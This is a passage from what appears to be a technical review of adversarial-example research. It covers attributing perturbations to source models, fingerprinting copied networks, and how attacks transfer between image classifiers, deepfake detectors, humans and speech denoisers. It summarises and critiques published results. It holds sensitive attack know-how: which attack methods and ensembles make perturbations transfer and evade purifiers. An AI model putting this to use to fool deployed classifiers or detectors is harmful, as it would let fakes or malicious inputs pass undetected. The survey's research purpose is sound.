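Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, tried this with three attacks and three architectures. The attacks were FGSM; DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it; and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The source models were an AlexNet, a VGG16 and a ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attribution network received the attacked images and chose between three options, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

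On CIFAR-10 it identified the attack method for 70 to 78 per cent of images when all three attacks used the l2 norm, and for 50 to 58 per cent when FGSM and DeepFool used l∞. It identified the source model for 50 per cent of C&W images and 83 per cent of l∞ FGSM images, with the other attacks in between. On MNIST it identified the source model for 84 to 100 per cent of images. The digits were probably easier because any change stands out against their plain black background.

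Attack settings were harder to identify. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 28 to 36 per cent at distinguishing three values of DeepFool's overshoot, the distance it goes past the boundary. On MNIST, it scored 32 per cent at distinguishing FGSM budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 67 to 70 per cent for the same task on CIFAR-10. The MNIST score is odd because an l∞ FGSM perturbation moves pixels by exactly the budget, so a few background pixels should be enough to tell 0.03 from 0.2. The attribution network or its training is probably at fault, so a score at chance does not prove that a trace is absent.

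The high scores are also open to doubt. DeepFool and C&W make each perturbation as small as they can, so its size depends on the source model, and the attribution network could have relied on size alone. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping perturbations of similar size, but the groups were too unbalanced to support a conclusion. They also seem to have trained each architecture only once per dataset, so the network may have learned to recognise three particular models and nothing general about AlexNets or ResNets.

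### Reading a network's design

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, ran a much larger experiment. They built 135 source models from every combination of:

- five architectures (ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13)
- three kernel sizes, the width in pixels of the patch that a convolutional filter covers
- three activation functions (ReLU, tanh and ELU), the nonlinear step after each layer
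- three levels of sparsity, the share of weights set to zero

The experiments used seven attacks. FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack rely on the model's gradients, though AutoAttack also includes a component that does not. NES and ZO-signSGD estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Square makes random changes and keeps the ones that raise the loss.

The attribution network is small, with four convolutional layers and about 150,000 parameters. Yao and colleagues gave it either the perturbed image, the true perturbation, or an estimate of the perturbation from a denoising network. Computing the true perturbation requires the original image, while the estimate requires only the perturbed image. The table gives results for ResNet9 models on CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 (l∞) and 0.5 (l2). Each score is the average accuracy for kernel size, activation function and sparsity. Random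 guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Attack | From the perturbed image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, l∞ | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, l∞ | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| PGD, l2 | 53.42% | 82.58% | 99.64% |
| C&W, l2 | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| NES, l∞ | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square, l∞ | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

The true perturbation from a gradient attack almost always identifies the source model. Accuracy is lower in the first column mostly because the photograph obscures small perturbations, such as those of C&W. Using a denoiser to estimate the perturbation recovers much of the lost accuracy.

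The exception is Square, which reliably fools undefended networks but whose perturbations contain little information that the attribution network could use. A perturbation can evidently fool a model without containing a recognizable trace of it. Gradient attacks leave a trace because they copy information about the model's weights into the image, whereas Square uses only whether each random change helped.

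In a harder version of the test, the attribution network had to identify all four attributes of all 135 models. From true l∞ PGD perturbations at 8/255, it got the architecture right 96 per cent of the time, the kernel size 98 per cent, the activation function 95 per cent and the sparsity 80 per cent. It got all four right in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for guessing. With l2 PGD perturbations of length 0.5, it got all four right in 97 per cent of cases. When the network used estimated perturbations instead of true ones, accuracy on all four attributes fell to about 45 per cent for both attacks.

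### Attributes or individual networks?

Yao and colleagues appear to have trained one network for each of the 135 combinations of attributes, since they report one accuracy per combination. They split the training and test data by image, so both sets contain perturbations from the same 135 networks. An attribution network that had memorised each network's style would score as well as one that had learned how a kernel size of 5 affects perturbations in general.

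Both kinds of trace are possible in principle. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is

∇f(x) = Wᵀ D a,

where W holds the weights of the hidden layer, a holds the weights of the output layer, and D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. With ReLU every slope is 0 or 1, while with tanh it can be anything in between. The activation function thus affects D in every network that uses it. W and a belong to one network.

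Two results suggest that the attribution network recognises individual source networks. The first is that it identified the sparsity level from l2 PGD perturbations 98 per cent of the time. Setting 37.5 per cent of the weights to zero hardly changes a network's accuracy, and it is hard to see what common pattern it would produce in perturbations from different networks. A system that recognised each network separately could easily identify its sparsity level.

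Yao and colleagues also trained an attribution network on attacks against one architecture and tested it on attacks against another, keeping the same range of kernel sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels. Accuracy fell quickly. If kernel size affected perturbations in the same way across architectures, the network should have recognized it in the new architecture too. Adding more architectures to the training set restored accuracy, but the test architectures were then no longer new.

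A better test would train several networks per combination from different random starts and hold some of them back. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that perturbations identify particular networks very well, but that the evidence that they also carry general marks of a design is weak. Recognising an individual network is stronger evidence that perturbations are tied to their source than recognising a design would be, but it is less useful in an investigation because the analyst must already have attacked that network.

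Accuracy can also fall when the test attack was not used in training. It held up fairly well within each of three families (l∞ gradient attacks, l2 gradient attacks, and attacks that estimate the gradient) but was poor between them. Training on four attacks together improved accuracy on everything except Square. Small variations in an attack mattered much less. Training on l∞ PGD with anything from 10 to 80 steps and testing on any other number in that range gave 93 to 95 per cent accuracy.

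Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks were much harder to trace to their source model. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because such networks have smaller input gradients. That explanation does not work well for l∞ PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its steps are the same size whether the gradient is small or large. Another possible explanation is that perturbations from different robust networks look more alike, which would follow if robust features are more widely shared across models, as Springer and colleagues suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation.

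### Traces of the attack method and the image class

Yao and colleagues mostly trained a separate attribution network for each attack method, and they used the same images for every source model. The networks therefore could not identify the source model from the attack method or the image class. Researchers have directly studied the traces that attack method and image class leave in perturbations in other experiments.

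In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which attack method had produced a perturbation when the source model could be any of four architectures. They used PGD, DeepFool, two versions of C&W and an attack confined to a small patch, with clean images as a sixth class. Given only the CIFAR-10 images, the network was right 57.5 per cent of the time and recognised only 12 per cent of clean images. Adding the true perturbation as an input raised overall accuracy to 94.2 per cent, and adding an estimated perturbation instead worked equally well. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, accuracy was 59.4 per cent with images alone, 95.7 per cent with the true perturbation and 85.5 per cent with the estimate. Because Souri and colleagues pooled the source models, the network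 could not rely on the traits of a single model, so the results show that attack methods leave their own marks.

To estimate a perturbation, they trained a network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracted its output from the input. This network is in effect a purifier, and they tested it as one. On CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of four classifiers on PGD images from about 2 per cent to between 91 and 93 per cent, with no loss on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet it raised accuracy on PGD images from below 1 per cent to between 26 and 38 per cent, compared with the 65 to 68 per cent that the classifiers reached on clean images. The attribution network still classified 99.9 per cent of those PGD images as PGD, so identifying a perturbation is evidently much easier than undoing it. These were also easy conditions for a purifier, since the attacks were not designed to counter it and it had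 been trained on the same attack methods.

Perturbations also carry information about the original image's class, even when the source model is untrained. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) computed one-step perturbations for CIFAR-10 images using a ResNet-18 with random weights, and found that the perturbations clustered by image class.

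A linear classifier can separate the perturbations by class because the attacker puts the true label into the loss. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the one-step perturbation is −y∇f(x) times a positive number. In a wide random two-layer network, the ReLU switches off about half the hidden units, and which half depends on the image. The remaining units still keep the gradient close to a fixed direction, Wᵀa, where W contains the hidden-layer weights and a the output weights. The averages that Zhang and colleagues calculate imply a cosine of about 0.7 between the gradient and Wᵀa. Perturbations for one class therefore point mostly one way, and those for the other class mostly the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the perturbations are linearly separable for two-layer networks that are random or have moved only slightly from their random start.

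Perturbations from a ResNet-18 trained with a large learning rate were less separable, but a linear classifier still did better on them than on the photographs.

This result shows that a classifier can read the label from a perturbation that contains no information about what cats or ships look like, so its success is not enough to show that perturbations contain useful features. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem because they tested the new networks on ordinary photographs, where an arbitrary direction from a random network should not help.

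### Does a clearer trace mean less transfer?

Yao and colleagues also compared attribution with transfer. They computed l∞ PGD perturbations on each of the 27 ResNet9 models and tested them on all the others. They then looked at which models the attribution network confused.

Attribution was generally more accurate when perturbations transferred poorly between models. Perturbations from ReLU networks often failed on networks with tanh or ELU, and the attribution network seldom confused those groups. Perturbations transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the attribution network often confused those networks. Yao and colleagues explain both transfer and attribution errors by how closely the models' gradients align.

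The earlier linear example shows why this relation should exist and also why it should be loose. If two models' weight vectors have equal length and cosine c, a perturbation computed on one keeps a fraction c of its effect on the other. Perturbations of length ε computed on the two models lie a distance ε√(2(1 − c)) apart. Suppose the remains of the photograph blur the analyst's view along the line between them by bell-curve noise with standard deviation s. The best guess is then right with probability

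Φ(ε√(2(1 − c)) / 2s).

If ε is four times s, the analyst is right 99.8 per cent of the time at c = 0 and 81 per cent at c = 0.9. If better denoising makes ε ten times s, the figure at c = 0.9 rises to 99 per cent, so a perturbation that keeps nine tenths of its effect on the other model can still be easy to trace.

Results for attacks designed to transfer fit this. At 8/255, the attribution network scored 95.1 per cent on true perturbations from PGD, 94.3 per cent on those from MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the steps, and 90.9 per cent on those from DMI-FGSM, which also varies the input at random. The more transferable attacks lowered the network's score by about four points at most.

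Yao and colleagues based a defence on this relation, in which the defender deploys a network whose attributes differ from those of the attacker's source model.

| Attributes that the defender changes | Accuracy on transferred attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.7% |
| Sparsity | 10.9% | 90.6% |
| Kernel size | 31.2% | 90.4% |
| Activation function | 50.1% | 91.7% |
| Kernel size and sparsity | 34.6% | 90.1% |
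| Activation function and sparsity | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Kernel size and activation function | 63.3% | 91.1% |
| All three | 66.3% | 91.2% |

The rise from 0 to 66.3 per cent is partly an effect of the baseline. In the top row the source and target appear to be the same network, so that row measures a white-box attack rather than transfer. The experiment has no control network with identical attributes retrained from a new random start, which would probably have resisted some of the perturbations too. The sparsity row suggests that the effect of a new random start is small, unless the sparse and dense networks shared a starting point.

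The activation function clearly matters, and kernel size adds to its effect. But the fully changed network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images it normally gets right. The defender also has to know the attacker's source model, and the attacker can switch to another or compute the perturbation on several at once. Dotter and colleagues expect that attribution would most likely fail against an attack computed on several models, because the image would contain traces of all of them.

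### Attribution without a list of suspects

In all these experiments, the attribution network chooses from a short list of known sources. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, consider an analyst who has no such list and must work backwards from the attack. The paper describes attackers by the model they have in mind, the changes they can make, and the outcome they want.

They prove that, for linear models, an observed attack cannot determine all three of the source model, the attacker's abilities and the attacker's goals. For any assumed abilities and goals, some source model makes the observed attack the best possible one. The same is true of the abilities if the model and goals are fixed, and of the goals if the model and abilities are fixed.

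Suppose an attacker changes two input values by d₁ and d₂ to raise the score w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, while keeping the total penalty k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² within a limit. The best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight divided by its penalty coefficient. An analyst who sees equal changes to both values therefore cannot tell from the perturbation alone whether the source model has weights (1, 1) with equal penalty coefficients, or weights (2, 1) with a coefficient twice as large for the first value.

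Choi and colleagues then built a method that searches for an attacker who would have produced the observed attacks. On synthetic data with 16 dimensions and a linear model, it scored at least 0.95 for reproducing the attacks, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.40 for recovering the attacker's source model, on a similar scale where 0 means no better than the initial guess. With quadratic models, the recovery score rose to between 0.64 and 0.72. The best attack on a quadratic model changes from input to input, so each new attack adds evidence about the model.

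Inferring the wrong attacker can still help in building a defence. Defences built with the inferred attacker gained about 90 to 100 per cent of the robustness that knowing the true attacker would have given. These models are much simpler than image classifiers, but the ambiguity applies to the larger experiments as well. Their accuracy depends on the true source being on the list and on the analyst having guessed the kind of attack correctly.

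### Fingerprinting a network

Someone can query a commercial model, train a new network on its answers and sell the copy. The model's owner can try to recognise the copy through its public interface by fingerprinting, which is attribution in reverse. The owner computes perturbations on the original model and checks whether they also work on the suspect.

Ordinary perturbations are not good enough, because many of them also work on independently trained networks. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, search for ones that pass only from a model to its copies. They score each perturbed image by

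(share of copies that give the target class) × (1 − share of independent models that give it).

To find images with a high score, they train 18 copies and 18 independent models and attack them all together. The search resembles Nakkiran's, except that the perturbations must also work on the copies.

The fingerprints separate copies from independent models, but not completely. On CIFAR-10, with the smallest perturbation budget (0.01), they worked 85 per cent of the time on new copies and 42 per cent on new independent models. With the largest (0.15), the figures were 98 and 75 per cent. Nakkiran's perturbations transferred far less often, but his task was easier because he could use faults that existed only in the source. A copy starts from its own random weights and is trained on the source's outputs, so it inherits only weaknesses that show up in those outputs. Some of these are probably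 common to most networks trained on the same data. Lukas and colleagues also note that the fingerprints favour pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which independent models tend to confuse anyway.

With 100 fingerprints, this gap is enough to tell copies from independent models. Lukas and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. Their method reached 1.0 on ten new networks of each kind, compared with 0.63 for an earlier method, IPGuard.

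Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, test whether a suspect model was copied from an original. They compute a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation that fools the original on most images, then add it to 100 images and record how the suspect's outputs change. A trained network compares these changes with the original's. It separated copies from independent models with an AUC of 1.0 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average similarity to the original was 0.99 for copies and between 0.05 and 0.30 for independent models, even though the independent models had trained on overlapping data. Perturbations made for individual images separated the two groups less well. Peng and colleagues argue that these describe the decision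 boundary only near one image, where a copy may differ from the original, while a universal perturbation captures the boundary's overall shape.

The fingerprinting results are better evidence of specificity than the scores for inferring a network's design, because the researchers tested on networks they had not used to build the method. The results also show that copies with different architectures and starting weights still respond like the original, so a perturbation is tied to its source partly by the function the source has learned, which another network can acquire.

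Retraining can remove the link between a fingerprint and its source model. Lukas and colleagues found that a copy adversarially trained from scratch gave the target class for only 15 per cent of fingerprints at a budget of 0.025, below the 75 per cent they required for a match, with no loss of clean accuracy. Copying the model by fine-tuning a network already trained on other photographs also removed the fingerprint if the thief had images from CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues' universal fingerprints lasted longer under adversarial training. It took 270 rounds to make a FashionMNIST copy look independent, and by then the copy's accuracy had dropped by 0.17.

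## Transfer experiments with image classifiers

In a transfer experiment, researchers compute perturbations for the same images on several models, test every model on all the perturbed images, and record the results in a transfer matrix. Usually, each row is a source model, each column is a target model, and each cell gives the attack success rate or the target's remaining accuracy. The diagonal cells show white-box attacks. Comparing rows shows which models make good sources, and comparing columns shows which targets are easy to fool. The matrix is usually asymmetric, because perturbations from model A can fool model B much more often than perturbations from B fool A.

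Researchers also count errors differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every wrong answer, including mistakes that the target would have made without an attack. One target, an adversarially trained network, was wrong on 39.7 per cent of images under a basic attack and 40.6 per cent under a better one. The attacks probably did not cause most of those errors. A stricter count includes only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

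Researchers have known from the start that adversarial perturbations can transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a fairly large share of their perturbed images also fooled networks with different architectures or starting weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the finding to other kinds of machine learning and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Also in 2016, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on several networks at once is more likely to fool another network.

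### Budget, attack method and target class

Transfer depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Katsman et al., 2018) tested perturbations made for one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 on five others that differed only in their random initialization. At a budget of about 1.3/255, the attack fooled the original network on 39 per cent of images and the others on 14 per cent. At about 7.7/255, the figures were 81 and 74 per cent. The networks seem to share few weaknesses at the small budget but nearly all at the large one.

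The choice of attack can matter even more. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred attacks designed to transfer, most of them using the same source model (a ResNet-50), the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table shows five of them. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the source, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

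| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD. It fools the source model almost every time but transfers worse than single-step FGSM, which fits Rossolini's finding that PGD tolerates dilution less well. MEF uses gradients from many points around the current image, and OPS averages gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed copies. A perturbation that works only on one exact input may exploit a narrow fold in the source model's decision boundary. To work on many altered copies, a perturbation must exploit something broader, which other models are more likely to share.

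Perturbations also transfer better when they are computed on several source models. When Wang and colleagues computed MI-FGSM perturbations on four convolutional networks together, the attack success rate rose from 14.5 to 32.2 per cent on ViT and from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent on Swin.

Transfer is much harder when the target model has to output a particular wrong class. BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients, fooled VGG-16 on 96.8 per cent of images when any error counted. When the class was chosen in advance, success fell to 27.2 per cent, even though the attack ran for 300 steps instead of 10. On ViT it fell from 54.3 to 4.4 per cent. A targeted perturbation has to move the image in a direction that leads to the chosen class on both models, rather than just out of the correct class.

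### Splitting a perturbation into parts

Nakkiran's experiments left open how much of an ordinary perturbation is specific to one network. To find out, He and colleagues tried to split perturbations into parts. They assumed that a perturbation d is a sum,

d = d(data) + d(architecture) + d(initialisation),

in which the first part works on any network trained for the task, the second on networks of one architecture, and the third only on a network with one particular random start.

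To isolate the initialisation part, they attacked one ResNet-18 to get d, then attacked nine other ResNet-18s jointly to get a shared perturbation s. They subtracted from d its component along s:

d(initialisation) = d − (d·u)u,

where u is s scaled to length 1. They tested each perturbation on five ResNet-18s that had played no part in the attack, with a budget of about 3.8/255.

| Perturbation | Success on source | Success on five new networks |
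|---|---|---|
| Whole perturbation, d | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Shared perturbation, s | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Initialisation part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

By the coefficients He and colleagues report, the component along s makes up only about 8 per cent of the squared length of d. Removing it lowered success on the source by 8 percentage points but cut success on the new networks by more than half. Most of an ordinary perturbation, measured by length, therefore seems to contribute little to transfer. An attacker can increase transfer by changing the weights of the two components. When He and colleagues weighted them equally and scaled the result to fill the budget, transfer rose from 51.0 to 56.4 per cent with no loss on the source.

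They then divided the shared perturbation in a similar way, using four architectures. They took the shared perturbation for one architecture, continued the attack on networks of the other three, and called the result the data part. They then removed the shared perturbation's component along the data part and called what remained the architecture part. Averaged over the four architectures, the architecture part fooled new networks of the source architecture on 41 per cent of images and new networks of other architectures on 28 per cent. The data part worked about equally well on both, at 57 and 60 per cent.

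The equation does not fully separate the two parts. The initialisation part should not transfer at all, yet it fooled new networks on a fifth of images. Subtraction removes only one shared direction, and there may be many. Using more networks to estimate s reduced the transfer of the initialisation part from 29.2 per cent with three networks in total to 20.3 per cent with ten. Nakkiran's perturbations transferred far less often, even at a larger l∞ budget. The 92 per cent of squared length left after the subtraction is therefore best read as an upper limit on the private share.

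He and colleagues also assumed that the parts lie at right angles. When they varied how much of the component along s they subtracted, the gap between success on the source and on the other networks was widest at 1.2 times the component rather than exactly 1. But the difference was only 4.5 percentage points, and their results for exact subtraction vary by more than that between experiments. The parts' success rates also do not sum to that of the whole perturbation, since each part alone fools the source nearly as often as the whole does.

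He and colleagues attributed the data part to the data only by elimination. All their networks learned CIFAR-10, and they never changed the training data to see whether this part changed with it. They also trained each network for only ten passes through the data, and their attack was fairly weak. It fooled the source network on only 81 per cent of images at a perturbation size of 7.7/255, while Nakkiran's ordinary PGD almost never failed at a similar size on the same architecture.

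### Gradient alignment and model complexity

In the linear example, the effect of a perturbation on a second model depended on the cosine between the two weight vectors. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a similar rule for nonlinear models. Let h be the gradient of the source's loss at the original image, and g the gradient of the target's loss. An attacker with an l2 budget ε moves the image by ε·h/|h|. If the target's loss is nearly linear over that distance, it rises by

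ε · (h·g)/|h| = ε · |g| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. A white-box attack on the target would raise the loss by ε|g|. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The factor |g| depends only on the target, so a target with large gradients is easier to fool from any source.

They add another factor that the formula leaves out, which is how much the source's loss would change after retraining on a fresh sample of data. An attack with many steps climbs towards a peak in the source's loss. If that peak exists only because of the source's particular training set, the target probably has no peak in the same place.

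These ideas were tested on several kinds of classifier trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, each in a simple version with strong regularisation and a more complex version with weak regularisation. Source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. For every kind of model, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool, while attacks crafted on the simple version transferred better. Sources trained on a fifth of the data did about as well. Alignment also correlated significantly with the ratio between the target's error rates under the transferred attack and under a white-box attack.

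The results were similar for detectors of malicious Android apps, except for random forests. These combine the votes of many decision trees, and they were easy to fool on the digits but much harder to fool on the apps. On the digits, the l2 attack changed almost every pixel slightly, and some trees relied on tiny thresholds. One tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In the malware test, the attacker could change only a few features of each app.

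These were two-class problems with small models, and the formula strictly applies only to a single small step. It still helps explain results in larger networks, but an attacker who cannot see the target's gradient cannot compute the alignment in advance.

### Robust models as sources

Adversarial training also tends to make a network's loss smoother, so adversarially trained networks might be good sources. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet with four small source architectures and eight larger targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They used MIG, an attack designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

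| Source of the perturbations | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Perturbations from robust networks transferred to standard targets only a little better than those from standard networks. The difference was much larger for robust targets (right-hand column), where perturbations from standard networks lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and those from other robust networks lowered it by 51. Robust networks seem to have fewer weaknesses but to share more of them. This would help explain why Yao and colleagues found perturbations from adversarially trained networks so hard to trace.

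Perturbations made on a standard network sometimes transferred better than those made on a robust one when the target was a larger network of the same family. Those from the standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the standard DenseNet201 to 8.5 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent for those from the robust DenseNet121. EfficientNets and vision transformers showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that part of a perturbation is specific to the architecture, and that adversarial training may replace this part with features that more models use. Awad and colleagues found that robust networks relied on parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while standard networks relied more on feather texture and background, though their evidence for this is a few example images.

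The attack budget was eight times the 2/255 that the robust networks had trained against, so nobody would expect them to withstand a white-box attack of that size. Their strong resistance to perturbations from standard networks is more surprising. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust networks themselves, using one recipe for convolutional networks and another for transformers, but downloaded the standard networks. Some of the similarity among robust networks may therefore come from shared training recipes.

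### Shared architecture, pretraining and data

Experiments with deepfake detectors test more cleanly what the source and target need to have in common. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (network architectures), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. On each detector, they computed perturbations meant to make 2,000 fake images pass as real, with a budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack and a version of C&W that averages over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise.

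Both attacks fooled their source detector on more than 99 per cent of images. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.2 per cent of images and C&W on 19.5 per cent, counting only fakes that the target detector had recognised before the attack. To find out what made attacks transfer more often, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with pairs that did not, while holding the other properties fixed.

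| Property shared by source and target | Gain with AutoAttack (percentage points) | Gain with C&W (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains are statistically significant. With AutoAttack, the backbone matters most and the training data hardly matters. With C&W, pretraining and data matter more than the backbone. In these experiments, the attack method determines which kind of similarity matters most, whereas He and colleagues treated the data and architecture parts of a perturbation as fixed. A perturbation that has to survive small rotations probably relies less on details of one architecture.

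The backbone effect may also be partly due to initialisation, because detectors with the same backbone and pretraining probably started from the same pretrained weights, and Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once. Many of the detectors also performed poorly. Their average AUC on a mixture of manipulations was 0.75, so some of the fakes may have been close to being classified as real before the attack.

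### Perturbations that influence people

Some perturbations also transfer weakly to humans. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, some of which had an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, then a flickering pattern, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

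As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which kept its size and texture but destroyed its effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to report the same data, gives the increase in errors over this control as 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, participants had to choose between two classes when the image belonged to neither. For example, they might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the class the perturbation was aimed at more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image.

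Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two perturbed versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the image that the networks scored higher for that class about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these experiments, the two versions were perturbed towards different classes, and participants' choices changed with the class they were asked about, which differences in sharpness or image quality cannot explain.

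With the smallest budget, people chose the answer the perturbation was designed to produce 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network that had played no part in the attack did so 85.3 per cent of the time. People also made few mistakes when naming the object in a perturbed image, even at 16/255. People are affected only when they have very little time or when the photograph gives them no reason to prefer either answer. The effect still suggests that some perturbations contain patterns that human vision also uses, which supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations exploit features of the data. But these perturbations were made using groups of networks, which favours shared features, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary PGD on a single model.

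### What a failed transfer means

If a perturbation transfers, the two models must share some weakness, but if it doesn't, they may still share one that the attack did not find. Nakkiran almost eliminated transfer between ResNet-18s by changing only the attack, and Wang and colleagues found that changing the attack raised the ResNet-50-to-ViT transfer rate from 7.5 to 90.6 per cent. Testing one source with one attack is therefore not enough to show that a perturbation is model-specific. Mamede and colleagues likewise conclude that transfer depends on the combination of source, attack and target.

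For each fake image, they also checked whether any perturbation from any other detector, made with either attack, fooled the target. On average, at least one did for 96.4 per cent of images, and for 64.5 per cent when they excluded every source that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all the fakes used to train the target. These are upper limits, because a real attacker would need many attempts and some way to learn which one had worked. But they show that an average success rate of 7 or 20 per cent does not mean the target is safe from transferred attacks.

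Wang and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 alone. With the same source model and a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM caused errors on 8.7 per cent of images, MEF on 44.3 per cent and OPS on 88.9 per cent. OPS was not designed against this purifier, but a perturbation that works on many randomly altered copies of an image is also more likely to survive the random changes that a diffusion purifier makes. The budget is large, and the purifier would probably do better against a smaller one. Even so, a purifier that stops I-FGSM may remove only the more fragile perturbations available to an attacker.

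## Transfer experiments with speech, language and vision-language models

Adversarial perturbations transfer fairly easily between many image classifiers, but researchers have had much less success transferring them between some other kinds of model. Some of the clearest failures involve speech denoisers, which remove background noise from recordings, and vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text.

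### Speech denoisers

Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used PGD to attack four open-source denoisers. They set a separate limit on the perturbation for each moment and frequency band, low enough for the speech itself to mask it. Fifteen audio specialists could tell perturbed recordings from clean ones 59 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. They could make out almost none of the words in the denoisers' output.

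The table shows how much each denoiser changed the intelligibility of its input, on a scale where perfect speech scores 1. Without an attack, the denoisers raised the score by about 0.04 on average.

| Target model | Attack computed on the target itself | Attacks computed on the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Full-SubNet+ | −0.49 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| FRCRN | −0.99 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
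| MP-SENet | −1.25 | 0.08 each time |

Every denoiser still improved the speech when the attack had been made for another model. Perturbations also failed to transfer between three published versions of Demucs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schwarzer and colleagues therefore wrote that the attacks appeared to be "entirely model-specific".

The final version, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, supports a slightly weaker claim. Schwarzer and colleagues added a test in which they attacked two versions of Demucs together and tried the resulting perturbation on the third, with an amplitude limit about four times as high. The speech got worse, especially in noisy and echoing recordings, but people could still understand it. Since they changed both the number of source models and the limit, the test does not show which change mattered.

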